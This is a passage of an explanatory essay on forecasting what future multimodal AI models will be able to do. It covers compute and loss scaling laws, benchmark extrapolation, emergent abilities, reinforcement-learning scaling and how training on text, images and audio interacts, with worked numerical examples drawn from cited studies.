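# Forecasting the abilities of future general-purpose multimodal AI models, and which abilities matter for judging their impact

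## What does it mean to forecast what an AI model will be able to do?

Capability forecasting means predicting what future AI models will be able to do. A capability forecast includes a test and a date so that anyone can check it afterwards. "AI will transform medicine" is too vague to check. A forecaster might instead predict that, by the end of 2028, a model on public sale will find fractures in a fixed set of 1,000 X-ray images at least as reliably as the median radiologist on a panel of 20. A forecaster who thinks this is likely but not certain adds a probability, such as 70%.

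People want such forecasts because models change within months, while evidence about their effects on people takes longer to gather. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, calls the problem this creates for governments the "evidence dilemma". A rule made too early may be useless or harmful, but waiting for conclusive data may leave a society exposed.

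### Models, tokens and tests

A general-purpose AI model is one that people can use for many different tasks, from summarising a contract to writing software. A modality is a kind of data, such as text, images, audio, video or protein sequences. A general-purpose multimodal model is one that developers train on several modalities and people use for many tasks. Bengio and colleagues also distinguish a model from a system. GPT-5 is a model that processes text, images and audio, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat interface, web access and other software. The distinction matters for forecasting because better software around a model can extend what it can do without changing the model itself.

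Nearly all these models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple computing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights, or parameters. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with the right answer and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Developers start with pre-training, in which they train the network on a very large amount of data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In post-training, they refine the model with worked examples and rewards for good answers.

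A network operates on numbers, so developers have to cut each kind of data into units and turn each unit into a list of numbers. For text, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so "forecasting" might become "forecast" and "ing". For images, the units are often small squares. A 224 × 224 pixel image cut into 16 × 16 pixel squares gives 14 × 14 = 196 units. A sound recording can become a sequence of short time slices, and a protein a sequence of amino acids. One network can then process these sequences together, and training can link the word "fracture" to the squares of an X-ray that show one.

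Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer spends on training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb puts it at

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Each token costs roughly two operations per parameter to predict and four more to work out how the weights should change. The European Commission gives an example in its guidelines for AI developers, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*: a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, for which the Commission puts the compute at 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. The rule of thumb gives the same figure.

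That model falls just short of the European Commission's legal threshold for general-purpose AI. Under the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission concedes that compute is an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", a phrase that appears in Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. It therefore excludes models above the threshold that do one narrow job, such as transcribing speech or forecasting the weather, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The boundary is partly a matter of judgment. Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt such models to many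 other tasks.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts data that its developers held back from training. Suppose a held-back sentence begins "The patient broke her" and the next token is "arm". A model that gives "arm" a probability of 0.5 has a loss of −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69 on that token. A model that gives it 0.1 has a loss of −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.30. The model's overall loss is the average over a large body of text, and lower is better. Although loss is precise, nobody can tell from a loss of 1.9 whether a model can find a fracture.

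Benchmarks measure what a model can do, using a fixed set of test tasks and a scoring rule. A well-known one, Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), consists of multiple-choice exam questions across dozens of subjects. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), GPT-3 answered about 44% of the questions correctly in 2020. By 2024 several models scored above 86%, close to the roughly 90% that human experts score. The test was then saturated, meaning that it was of little use for comparing the best models.

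### Capability, habit, use and impact

Several steps lie between a model's high score and an effect on the world, and each can succeed or fail independently of the others. People often overlook these steps and treat the score as if it were already an effect.

A model's capability is what it can do when someone prompts it well and equips it properly. For a model that reads X-rays, that means providing the full-resolution image and the patient's history. Testers can easily underrate a capability, because results depend on how they prompt the model. Bengio and colleagues recount that language models' ability to add large numbers improved sharply once people prompted them to work step by step. A failure may therefore only show that the testers chose a poor prompt, whereas a single well-run success shows that the model can do the task.

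A model's propensity is what it tends to do in ordinary use. A model might find fractures very well in tests but describe injuries that are not there when used on a busy ward, with blurred images and hurried questions. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has companies examine propensities separately from capabilities, with the tendency to make things up as the standard example. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* also lists "affordances" from the code, meaning what a model's surroundings allow it to do, for example by giving it access to tools.

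Use is what people do with the model. A hospital may buy it and ignore it, or let it read every image overnight. Impact is the change that follows for people and institutions: fewer missed fractures, perhaps, or fewer posts for junior radiologists. In medicine, AI systems that match human diagnostic accuracy in research settings often need another three to five years to come into use, because of regulatory approval, integration into clinical routine and physician training, according to Bengio and colleagues. Programmers took up coding assistants much faster, within one to four years of release. The impact of a capability also depends on how other people respond to it, according to the same report, as quoted in Computer Weekly.

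Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it measurably changes society. (Language models drafted most of their text and the researchers checked and revised it, so it is more useful as an overview of the field than as new evidence.) In their example, a computer scientist predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045, and both may be right. The gap between the two dates is hard to predict from history, which includes both slow and fast examples. Productivity across American manufacturing rose two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months.

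Which link to forecast depends on the decision being made. A ministry planning retraining schemes can watch deployment and wages and adjust as they change. Someone guarding against AI-assisted cyberattacks has to look at capability, because a few users may be able to do damage long before the technology is widespread.

### Zeroth-order and first-order forecasts

The terms "zeroth-order" and "first-order" come from mathematics, where a zeroth-order approximation of a curve uses only its current height and a first-order approximation also uses its slope. A strict zeroth-order forecast therefore assumes that nothing changes, but in discussions of AI it usually means today's best system plus whatever small improvements feel reasonable. A first-order forecaster measures the past rate of progress, extends it, and then adjusts for reasons the rate may change.

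The two can end up far apart. Suppose the best model's score on a test was 20% in 2023, 33% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 67% in 2026, and a forecaster wants to predict the score for 2029.

| Year | Best score so far | Zeroth-order guess | Straight line | Odds double each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 20% | | | |
| 2024 | 33% | | | |
| 2025 | 50% | | | |
| 2026 | 67% | | | |
| 2027 | | 70% | 83% | 80% |
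| 2028 | | 73% | 98% | 89% |
| 2029 | | 75% | 114% | 94% |

The zeroth-order guess of 75% implies that progress is about to slow to a fraction of its past rate, and the guesser has given no reason for that. The straight line adds the average past gain of just under 16 points a year and reaches an impossible 114%. Extrapolating the odds of a correct answer, which are the share right divided by the share wrong, avoids this problem. In this series, the odds went from 1/4 to 1/2 to 1 to 2. If they keep doubling, they will reach 16 in 2029, which is a score of 16/17, or 94%.

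The last step is to adjust the forecast. If 5% of the test's official answers are wrong, a perfect model would score about 95%, so the forecaster should lower the 94% forecast, perhaps to 90%. A planned jump in training budgets is a reason to forecast an earlier date, and a shortage of data a later one. Many other curves also fit the four data points. The choice of curve matters little for 2027, where the forecasts from the line and the odds differ by three percentage points, but it matters a good deal for 2029.

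Zeroth-order thinking is often the right choice outside fast-moving fields. The statistician Jacob Steinhardt, who used first-order methods in 2023 to describe a model of 2030, makes the case for it in his lecture slides *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting* (2025). In his example, a student adds up the problems in an assignment and estimates that it will take seven hours. The student starts at one in the afternoon and finishes at three in the morning, as with the last three assignments. Averaging the times for those three would have given a better forecast than thinking hard about the fourth. The course-book chapter of the same name adds that the United States deported 337,287 people in 2018, close to the 332,227 it deported in 2016, despite a change of president.

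The chapter uses the early weeks of Covid-19 to show that the choice of which trend to extend can matter as much as the decision to extend one. In late February 2020, extending the trend in free intensive-care beds gave no warning because the number was roughly flat, but extending the trend in the logarithm of British case numbers did.

AI forecasters face the same problem with tasks that no model can yet do. If every model scores zero on a test, the trend line is flat, and extending it predicts zero forever. *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, argues that extrapolation works fairly well for tasks that models already perform at some minimal level and badly for the rest. It adds that most of AI's future economic value should come from the second group, so a forecaster who only extrapolates will greatly underestimate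 what is coming. This diagnosis seems right, but it is less clear that the error always runs in that direction, because models may keep scoring zero on some tasks for a long time.

Existing trends can also run into limits. Covid cases were doubling perhaps every 4.5 days in early 2020, and at that rate the whole world would have caught the disease within about four months. Forecasters often allow for limits by using an S-shaped curve, which starts out exponential and flattens towards a ceiling (the doubling odds in the table follow one). This suits test scores, which cannot pass 100%. For quantities without an obvious ceiling, the chapter suggests that growth more often continues at a slower pace, and training compute has roughly done so. The computing time used in the largest AI experiments grew about tenfold a year between 2012 and 2018, while Bengio and colleagues put the recent growth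 of training compute for the largest models at about fivefold a year. Forecasts of either a halt or continued tenfold growth would therefore have been wrong.

Even a well-measured trend doesn't show what reaching a given level would mean. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on the advocacy site If Anyone Builds It, grants that steady trends often continue for another year or two, but objects that people mostly want to know which level corresponds to an important event in the world. This objection applies most strongly to forecasts of impact. A forecast about a named test avoids it but tells the reader less.

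### Where forecasts come from and who uses them

Forecasts of AI capabilities draw on four kinds of evidence:

- Scaling laws are fitted formulas that relate a model's loss or test performance to its size, its data or its training compute, and a forecaster can apply them to a model larger than any that exists.
- Trend lines extend past results through time, whether scores on one benchmark, an index that combines many benchmarks, or the length of task that a model can complete.
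- Human judgement enters through surveys of experts, forecasting tournaments and prediction markets, where people weigh evidence that no single curve captures.
- Physical and economic limits on chips, electricity, data and money put a bound on how far developers can scale up by a given date.

Sarma and colleagues also treat large technology companies' spending as a signal, because it amounts to a bet on future capabilities. They note, however, that the biggest investors often make the boldest predictions, so their spending does not independently confirm those predictions.

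AI developers use these forecasts the most. They and their investors use scaling laws to decide how much to spend on a training run, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars before anyone sees the finished model. Several leading companies have also promised stricter safeguards once a model reaches certain dangerous capabilities, and to have those safeguards ready in time, they need to estimate when that will happen.

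Regulators also need forecasts. EU law requires developers to notify the European Commission while they are still developing a model with "systemic risk", the law's term for possible large-scale harm. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice have discussed with the Commission how to estimate when systems might reach higher levels of capability, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

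Insurers need forecasts of AI abilities to price cyber policies. A policy sold today covers attacks over the coming year, including some that use models not yet released, and past claims are only a rough guide to those attacks. Researchers use forecasts to decide what to measure. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, as Sarma and colleagues note, so a team writing test questions now has to make them hard enough for models it has never seen.

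## Can a model's performance be predicted from the computing power used to train it?

Forecasters can often predict a language model's loss from its training compute. In one case, they used only training runs with at most a ten-thousandth of the final model's compute. They are much worse at predicting its score on a particular test. To do so, they usually choose a model size and amount of data that fit the compute budget, use a scaling law to predict the loss, and then use another curve to predict the test score from the loss. Nearly all the evidence comes from text models, and adding other modalities complicates the formulas.

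### From compute to loss

Since training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, a developer with a fixed budget can train a large model on little data or a smaller model on more. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, to find the best split. They fitted the losses with what is now the standard formula:

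L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. For example, many different words could follow "She went to the". A/N^a is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss due to limited data. The exponents a and b set how fast these extra losses shrink as N and D grow. With a = 0.35, doubling the number of parameters cuts the extra loss from limited size by about a fifth.

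Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and refitted the formula. They got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. The table applies these constants to Gopher and Chinchilla, two DeepMind models that used about the same compute, and to a hypothetical model with ten times Chinchilla's compute.

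| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.0503 | 0.1321 | 1.9996 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.9739 |
| Ten times Chinchilla's compute | 221 billion | 4.43 trillion | 0.0546 | 0.0493 | 1.9211 |

Hoffmann and colleagues built Chinchilla to test their formula. It is a quarter of Gopher's size but beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks because it was trained on more data. With the refitted constants, the best split for Chinchilla's compute budget of 5.88 × 10²³ FLOP is about 73 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion tokens, close to what DeepMind used. Researchers in 2020 had recommended using most of any extra compute to make models larger. For ten times the compute, they recommended 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens, and developers trained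 several very large models on too little data.

The last row shows that ten times the compute lowers loss by only 0.053. Researchers often quote perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. It is the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same loss, and here it falls from 7.2 to 6.8.

Small errors in the constants therefore matter a lot. With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.921, but with the refitted constants, a model would need ten times Chinchilla's compute to reach that loss. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the discrepancy to fitting software that had stopped too early, and Hoffmann's team confirmed this.

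Even careful fitting leaves a wide range of possible forecasts. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and looked for other constants that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. When they extended the curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run, estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. The standard procedure had missed the best possible fit in all four cases, so better software would narrow the range. It would not eliminate it, since on synthetic data the estimates from two fits within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of about 75. These factors look so large partly because the loss curve is so flat that a tiny difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute.

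Poor tuning adds to the problem. Training depends on settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights, and small models are especially sensitive to these settings. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings per model size, they could not see a scaling law. With 256 combinations, they found one that stayed accurate over about a tenfold increase in scale. Beyond that range, independent estimates of E varied widely.

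### From loss to test scores

Accuracy on a test usually follows an S-shaped curve as loss falls, climbing from the level of guessing to a ceiling. A common formula is the logistic curve:

accuracy = g + h / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀))),

where g is the score from guessing, g + h is the ceiling, L₀ is the loss at the midpoint of the climb, and k sets its steepness.

This example uses two invented multiple-choice tasks with four options per question, so guessing scores 25%. Both have a ceiling of 95% and a steepness of 30. Task A has its midpoint at a loss of 1.95, and task B at 1.85. The small model in the table has 10 billion parameters and is trained on 200 billion tokens, which takes about 2% of the compute used to train Chinchilla.

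| Model | Predicted loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 2.131 | 25.3% | 25.0% |
| Chinchilla | 1.974 | 48% | 27% |
| Ten times Chinchilla's compute | 1.921 | 74% | 32% |

A forecaster who has only the small model cannot tell these tasks apart. On a test of 500 questions, a guesser's score varies by chance by about two percentage points, far more than the gap of 0.3. But the largest model scores 74% on one task and 32% on the other. Even a forecaster who knows the loss precisely can learn almost nothing from the flat lower part of the curve about where the climb begins. Forecasts improve sharply once some of the models' scores have started to rise.

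### How forecasts have fared

The best-known success is OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI used models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute to predict GPT-4's final loss on a body of the company's own code. It made the prediction soon after GPT-4's training run began, without using any partial results, and the prediction was very accurate.

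OpenAI also used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a test of writing short Python programs. It forecast the average logarithm of the pass rate, which is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed. A small model may solve a problem only once in a thousand tries, but with enough tries researchers can measure that rate and track how it rises in larger models. Since zero has no logarithm, the method works only if every model solves every problem at least once.

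OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The report shows the result for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. OpenAI describes its forecasts for the other five groups as almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest. Because OpenAI registered the forecasts before training ended, they are stronger evidence than a curve fitted afterwards. But it left out the problems that small models could hardly solve, and forecasting new abilities depends on problems of that kind.

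Independent tests have found that forecasts work over a smaller range of computing power. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) describes a backtest, in which researchers forecast a known result from earlier data alone. They forecast pass rates on one benchmark for Pythia-12B, an open model that took about 2.16 × 10²² FLOP to train. The forecasts were useful if they drew on models trained with at least about a hundredth of that compute. When they drew only on smaller models, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable.

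Performance on many tasks does not follow a simple curve. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Accuracy closely fit a straight line against the transformed loss on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, were too noisy, or showed no trend.

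The 39% applies to one collection of tasks and models, and some of the tasks with sudden jumps might fit an S-shaped curve in hindsight. The results also changed easily, which is more worrying for forecasters. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, accuracy rose and fell in one research group's experiments but followed a clean trend in another's, where the questions had a different number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's models showed no trend because their losses covered too narrow a range, but a trend appeared when the range was wider.

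A more flexible method can reduce the errors. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network on the histories of 144 training runs. The network uses a model's past scores and the probabilities the model gives to individual tokens, whereas a scaling law uses only the average loss. Across 66 tasks, the network's predictions missed the true accuracy by 1.99 percentage points on average, against 3.56 for logistic curves, even though the curves had the advantage of being given the true future loss. The network's uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate, as the ranges meant to contain 80% of results contained 77.6%.

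The network uses the first 20% of a training run to predict the rest, which is easier than forecasting the performance of a model whose training hasn't begun. Accuracy also often changes little over the remaining 80%. On MMLU, predicting the average score from past runs gave an error of 3.87 points, and the logistic curve was only slightly better, at 3.57. The network's error was 2.02. On unfamiliar families of models, logistic curves did about four times worse than on repeat runs of familiar ones.

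### Do models with equal loss have equal abilities?

There is evidence that loss determines ability among models trained on the same data, which would let a forecaster ignore the other differences between them. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) examined how loss on one body of text relates to loss on others and on test tasks. The choice of training data determined the relationship, while model size, training settings and even large differences in design had little effect.

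Lourie and colleagues made a stronger claim in 2026 that models trained on the same data with equal perplexity have equal abilities, even when those abilities can't be predicted in advance. They checked this with a few simple tests on two model designs, and all the results fell on a common trend. This helps developers compare designs using little compute, since the design that reaches a given loss with less compute is better, but it does not predict what a model will be able to do at that loss.

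Computing power alone does not predict performance when the training data differ. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) trained two series of models with the same design and data sources but different proportions of web pages, code, mathematics and other text. At equal compute, the two series scored differently on tests of common sense and reasoning. Publicly released models with similar average losses on the test material also had quite different scores.

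This is unsurprising, since an average gives every token equal weight. A model can lower its loss by predicting commas better, without getting any better at arithmetic. Ge and colleagues got more accurate forecasts by giving more weight to the tokens that mattered for each skill. But they had to learn the weights from the scores of existing models, so the method needs models that already show some of the skill.

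### Sudden abilities

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They conclude that nobody can predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models. If they are right, forecasts based on computing power will miss some of the most important changes.

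Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps can be a "mirage" produced by how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and a test gives credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right 70% of the time, independently of the others, produces a perfect answer 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 3% of the time. At 80% per token the score is 11%, at 90% it is 35%, and at 99% it is 90%. The score appears to jump even though accuracy per token improves steadily, and someone who measured accuracy per token would have expected the improvement.

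The reply explains only some of the jumps. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, notes that others remain under smoother scoring. In some experiments, researchers train the same model several times from different random starting points. Some of the resulting models have the ability and the rest lack it, even though the average over many runs rises gradually.

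*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives an example of a jump that scoring cannot explain. On a retrieval task, a model cannot solve problems of a given difficulty at all unless it has a minimum number of layers. This shows that real thresholds can exist, but not how many of the jumps on ordinary benchmarks they cause.

Forecasters should predict a measure that changes smoothly and then convert it into the score of interest, as OpenAI did with pass rates. The conversion matters because users often need the whole answer to be right. A program with one wrong token may not run, so users will experience a sudden change even if the model's underlying skill grew steadily.

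### What post-training changes

The laws so far describe pre-training, but the models people use have also been post-trained. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore tried to predict the best score developers can reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. Using results from about 7,000 models, they drew an S-shaped boundary for each of six benchmarks, intended to sit above 98% of models' scores. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the boundary was 83% on an instruction-following test and 54% on a set of very hard maths problems.

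They fitted each boundary to models from one period and checked it against later ones. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of models below the line stayed within two percentage points of the target. That margin allows 4% of new models to exceed a line meant for 2%, twice the intended share. The check covered only amounts of compute that the earlier models had reached, so it shows that the boundaries are fairly stable over time but provides little evidence about much larger models.

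On the maths problems, the boundary kept rising. Zhang and colleagues estimate that for models with 13 billion parameters, it rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models in their data. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that relies more on knowledge than the maths problems do, it rose from 15% to 52%. Pre-trained models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it in maths. Post-training seems to add much more to reasoning than to knowledge, so forecasts based on pre-training compute alone will become inaccurate soonest on reasoning.

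Much of that improvement comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. It has its own scaling law. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits the pass rate R with a curve that levels off:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

Here C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, R₀ is the pass rate before that training starts, and A is the ceiling on the pass rate. C_mid is the compute that gives half the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The research behind the formula took more than 400,000 hours of chip time, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated).

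Early results give a poor estimate of the ceiling. Suppose a model starts with a pass rate of 30%, and B is 1. One curve has a ceiling of 60% and reaches half its gain after 10,000 chip-hours, and another has a ceiling of 90% and reaches half its gain after 21,000. Both give a pass rate of 35% after 2,000 chip-hours, but after 100,000 the first gives 57% and the second gives 80%.

Recent tests suggest that these forecasts are reliable only for small increases in compute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped law with a simpler one that rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Both fitted the existing data almost perfectly. Their predictions were highly reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics, but varied more in coding and planning. By comparison, OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 spanned a thousandfold increase in compute.

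### Longer reasoning and undisclosed compute

The amount of computing done at answer time also affects the score. Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and users can pay for longer reasoning or several attempts. A model that solves a problem on 5% of attempts has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 20 independent attempts. If software can identify the right answer, for instance by running a program against tests, these extra attempts raise the score without further training. Forecasters therefore have to state how much answer-time computing they assume.

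A model's score also depends on its prompt. Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, predicted scores from training compute and prompt length, using prompts with up to 511 worked examples. They fitted their formula to 12 versions of Llama-2, an open model from Meta, and tested it on five other models. Most errors were below 7 points on a 100-point scale, but one was 26.

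More basically, people outside the AI companies often don't know how much compute was used to train a model. OpenAI published its forecasts for GPT-4 but withheld the model's size and compute, citing competition and safety. When Zhang and colleagues extended their work to leading commercial models, they could use only the ones whose training compute was known.

Outsiders can estimate the missing compute figure, but errors in that estimate carry over into the predicted loss and task score. If someone thinks Chinchilla used three times its actual compute, the formula gives a loss about 0.03 too low, and the forecast for task A is 62% instead of 48%. For current models, the estimate would also have to include reinforcement learning, which has a different scaling law. Many outside forecasters therefore leave compute out and extrapolate from past test scores over time.

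## What changes when models are trained on more kinds of data?

Training on images or sound as well as text gives a model abilities that text alone would not, such as spotting a fracture on an X-ray. But training on the extra data takes more compute, and the modalities compete for the same parameters. Three studies from 2026 measured this competition and reached different conclusions about how much it harms a model's language ability. There is less evidence about unfamiliar data such as genomes, and much of it comes from models built for a single field.

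### Why developers add modalities

In his 2023 forecast, Jacob Steinhardt gave economic demand as one of two reasons to expect developers to train general models on more and more kinds of data. For example, a biochemist might want to describe in plain English a change to a protein, then see the edited protein and read an explanation of it. This requires a model that handles both proteins and language. Steinhardt expected similar demand to lead developers to add biomedical data, computer-aided engineering designs and any other kind of data that matters to a large industry.

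The second reason is that developers are running out of good text. *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and New York University, gives the same reason for training on video. Steinhardt pointed to even larger sources. He expected astronomy to produce exabytes of data a day before long (an exabyte is a million terabytes) and put genomics at about 0.1 exabytes a day. By comparison, 15 trillion tokens of text take up around 60 terabytes at four bytes per token, an amount genomics produces in under a minute at Steinhardt's rate.

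But the number of bytes in a dataset is a poor guide to how much a model can learn from it. Any two people's genomes are about 99.9% identical, and much of a telescope image is empty sky.

Steinhardt also listed network traffic, low-level machine code, molecular structures and brain scans as possible additions to training data. He argued that because people have little intuition for such data, a model trained on them might form concepts that people lack. It might understand genes and stars much better than people do and still fail at basic physical tasks. If so, a forecaster could not infer its abilities from how intelligent it seemed in conversation.

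### A scaling law for text, images and sound

*Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) extended the scaling law for text models to images and audio. Its 268 experiments used models with 457 million to 8.3 billion parameters and up to 150 billion tokens per run.

All were mixture-of-experts models. In each layer, a small router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts, so the model uses only some of its parameters for each token, rather than all of them as a dense model does.

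Khandelwal and colleagues fitted a separate loss for each modality with the usual formula, L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b. They then replaced the number of parameters N and the number of tokens D with effective values:

N_eff = N × e^(c(1 − h))

D_eff = U × φ(r) × e^(v₁h₁ + v₂h₂).

Here h is the modality's own share of the training tokens, and h₁ and h₂ are the shares of the other two. U is the number of unique tokens, and φ(r) is the value of training on them r times. The constants c, v₁ and v₂ come from fitting the formula to the experiments.

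N_eff accounts for modalities sharing the model's capacity. The fitted value of c is −0.46 for text, −0.85 for images and −1.87 for audio. When text makes up 10% of the training tokens, the model learns it as well as a text-only model with 66% of the parameters would from the same data. The corresponding figure is 47% for images and 19% for audio, so audio loses the most from sharing a model.

The last factor in D_eff describes cross-modal transfer, which is how much training on one modality helps or harms performance in another. A negative v means harm. For example, in a mixture of 1 trillion text tokens and 100 billion image tokens, images make up 9.1% of the total. The v for the effect of images on text is −0.558, so the text counts as e^(−0.558 × 0.091) ≈ 95% of its actual amount. Adding the images has the same effect on the data term as removing 50 billion text tokens.

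Text harms images more than images harm text because there is so much more text. The fitted effect of text on images (v) is −0.583, so when text makes up 90.9% of the data, 100 billion image tokens are worth only 59 billion. Images do the most harm to audio, with a v of −0.795. Audio has no clear effect on text or images. Its fitted values are slightly positive, but they vary widely when Khandelwal and colleagues leave out some of the runs.

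### The falling value of repeated data

Good data are scarce in many modalities, so developers often train on the same examples several times. The formula for the value of r passes is

φ(r) = 1 + R × (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/R)),

where R is the most that repetition can ever add, measured in passes over fresh data. It is 1.00 for images and 1.76 for audio.

Suppose a developer trains a model on the same 5 billion image tokens five times. The model processes 25 billion tokens, but φ(5) = 1 + 1.00 × (1 − e^(−4)) ≈ 1.98, so those tokens are equivalent to only 5 × 1.98 ≈ 9.9 billion fresh tokens. The table shows how much each pass adds.

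| Pass over 5 billion tokens | Value for images (billions of fresh tokens) | Value for audio (billions of fresh tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Second | 3.16 | 3.81 |
| Third | 1.16 | 2.16 |
| Fourth | 0.43 | 1.22 |
| Fifth | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Total | 9.9 | 12.9 |

The formula seems to overrate audio slightly. In the experiments, five passes over 5 billion audio tokens gave about the same loss as one pass over 10 billion fresh ones. Repetition did little harm in the smallest models, probably because they were too small to benefit from more fresh data.

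Earlier work on text found that developers could repeat data up to four times with little loss. That work used dense models, so comparing against it can't show that images and audio lose their value faster than text when repeated. Khandelwal and colleagues cite newer evidence that repeating text also degrades mixture-of-experts models more than dense ones. Either way, a developer with few medical scans can't make up for the shortage by training on them many times.

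The best mixture also depends on what the developer wants. Khandelwal and colleagues calculate it for a model with 120 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, giving equal weight to text, images and audio. It leaves out more than a third of the 15 trillion text tokens available, and uses 1 trillion image tokens 2.6 times and 500 billion audio tokens 5.3 times. A company that mainly sells a coding assistant would keep more of the text.

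### How well the law predicts new runs

Khandelwal and colleagues tested the law on three runs that they had not used to fit it. In one, they trained a larger model, with 12.6 billion parameters, on 200 billion tokens. In the other two, they continued training a finished text model on a mixture of all three modalities. Eight of the nine predicted losses were within 2.6% of the true value.

The ninth was 6.7% too low. It was the text loss in a run where only 10 billion of the 50 billion new tokens were text. The loss rose sharply when training on the new modalities began and did not have time to settle. This failure matters because many developers build multimodal models from finished text models.

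A small percentage error in loss can also correspond to a large difference in compute. Ten times the compute would lower Chinchilla's predicted loss by only 2.7%, and the error for text in the larger run was 2.5%.

The law's predictions were less accurate when extrapolated further. When Khandelwal and colleagues fitted it only to models with up to 875 million parameters, its worst error on the 8.3-billion-parameter models was 8.3%. When they used all sizes up to 4.9 billion, it was 2.5%. These models are small by commercial standards, and the law has no term for reinforcement learning or longer reasoning.

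Some parts of the law have better support than others. Leaving out repetition raised the law's typical error by 49%, and leaving out shared capacity raised it by 38%. Leaving out cross-modal transfer barely changed the typical error, though the worst error rose from 2.2% to 2.6%. In a mixture of two modalities, the capacity and transfer terms both depend on the share of the other modality, so either term can partly make up for the loss of the other term. The experiments are therefore better evidence that mixing modalities hurts performance than that cross-modal transfer causes the harm.

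### Do images make a model worse at language?

Tong and colleagues found little interference between text and images. They trained one model on 520 billion text tokens and others on the same amount of text plus about 520 billion tokens of other data. A model trained with added video predicted ordinary web text at least as well as the text-only model, but the one trained with added captioned images did worse.

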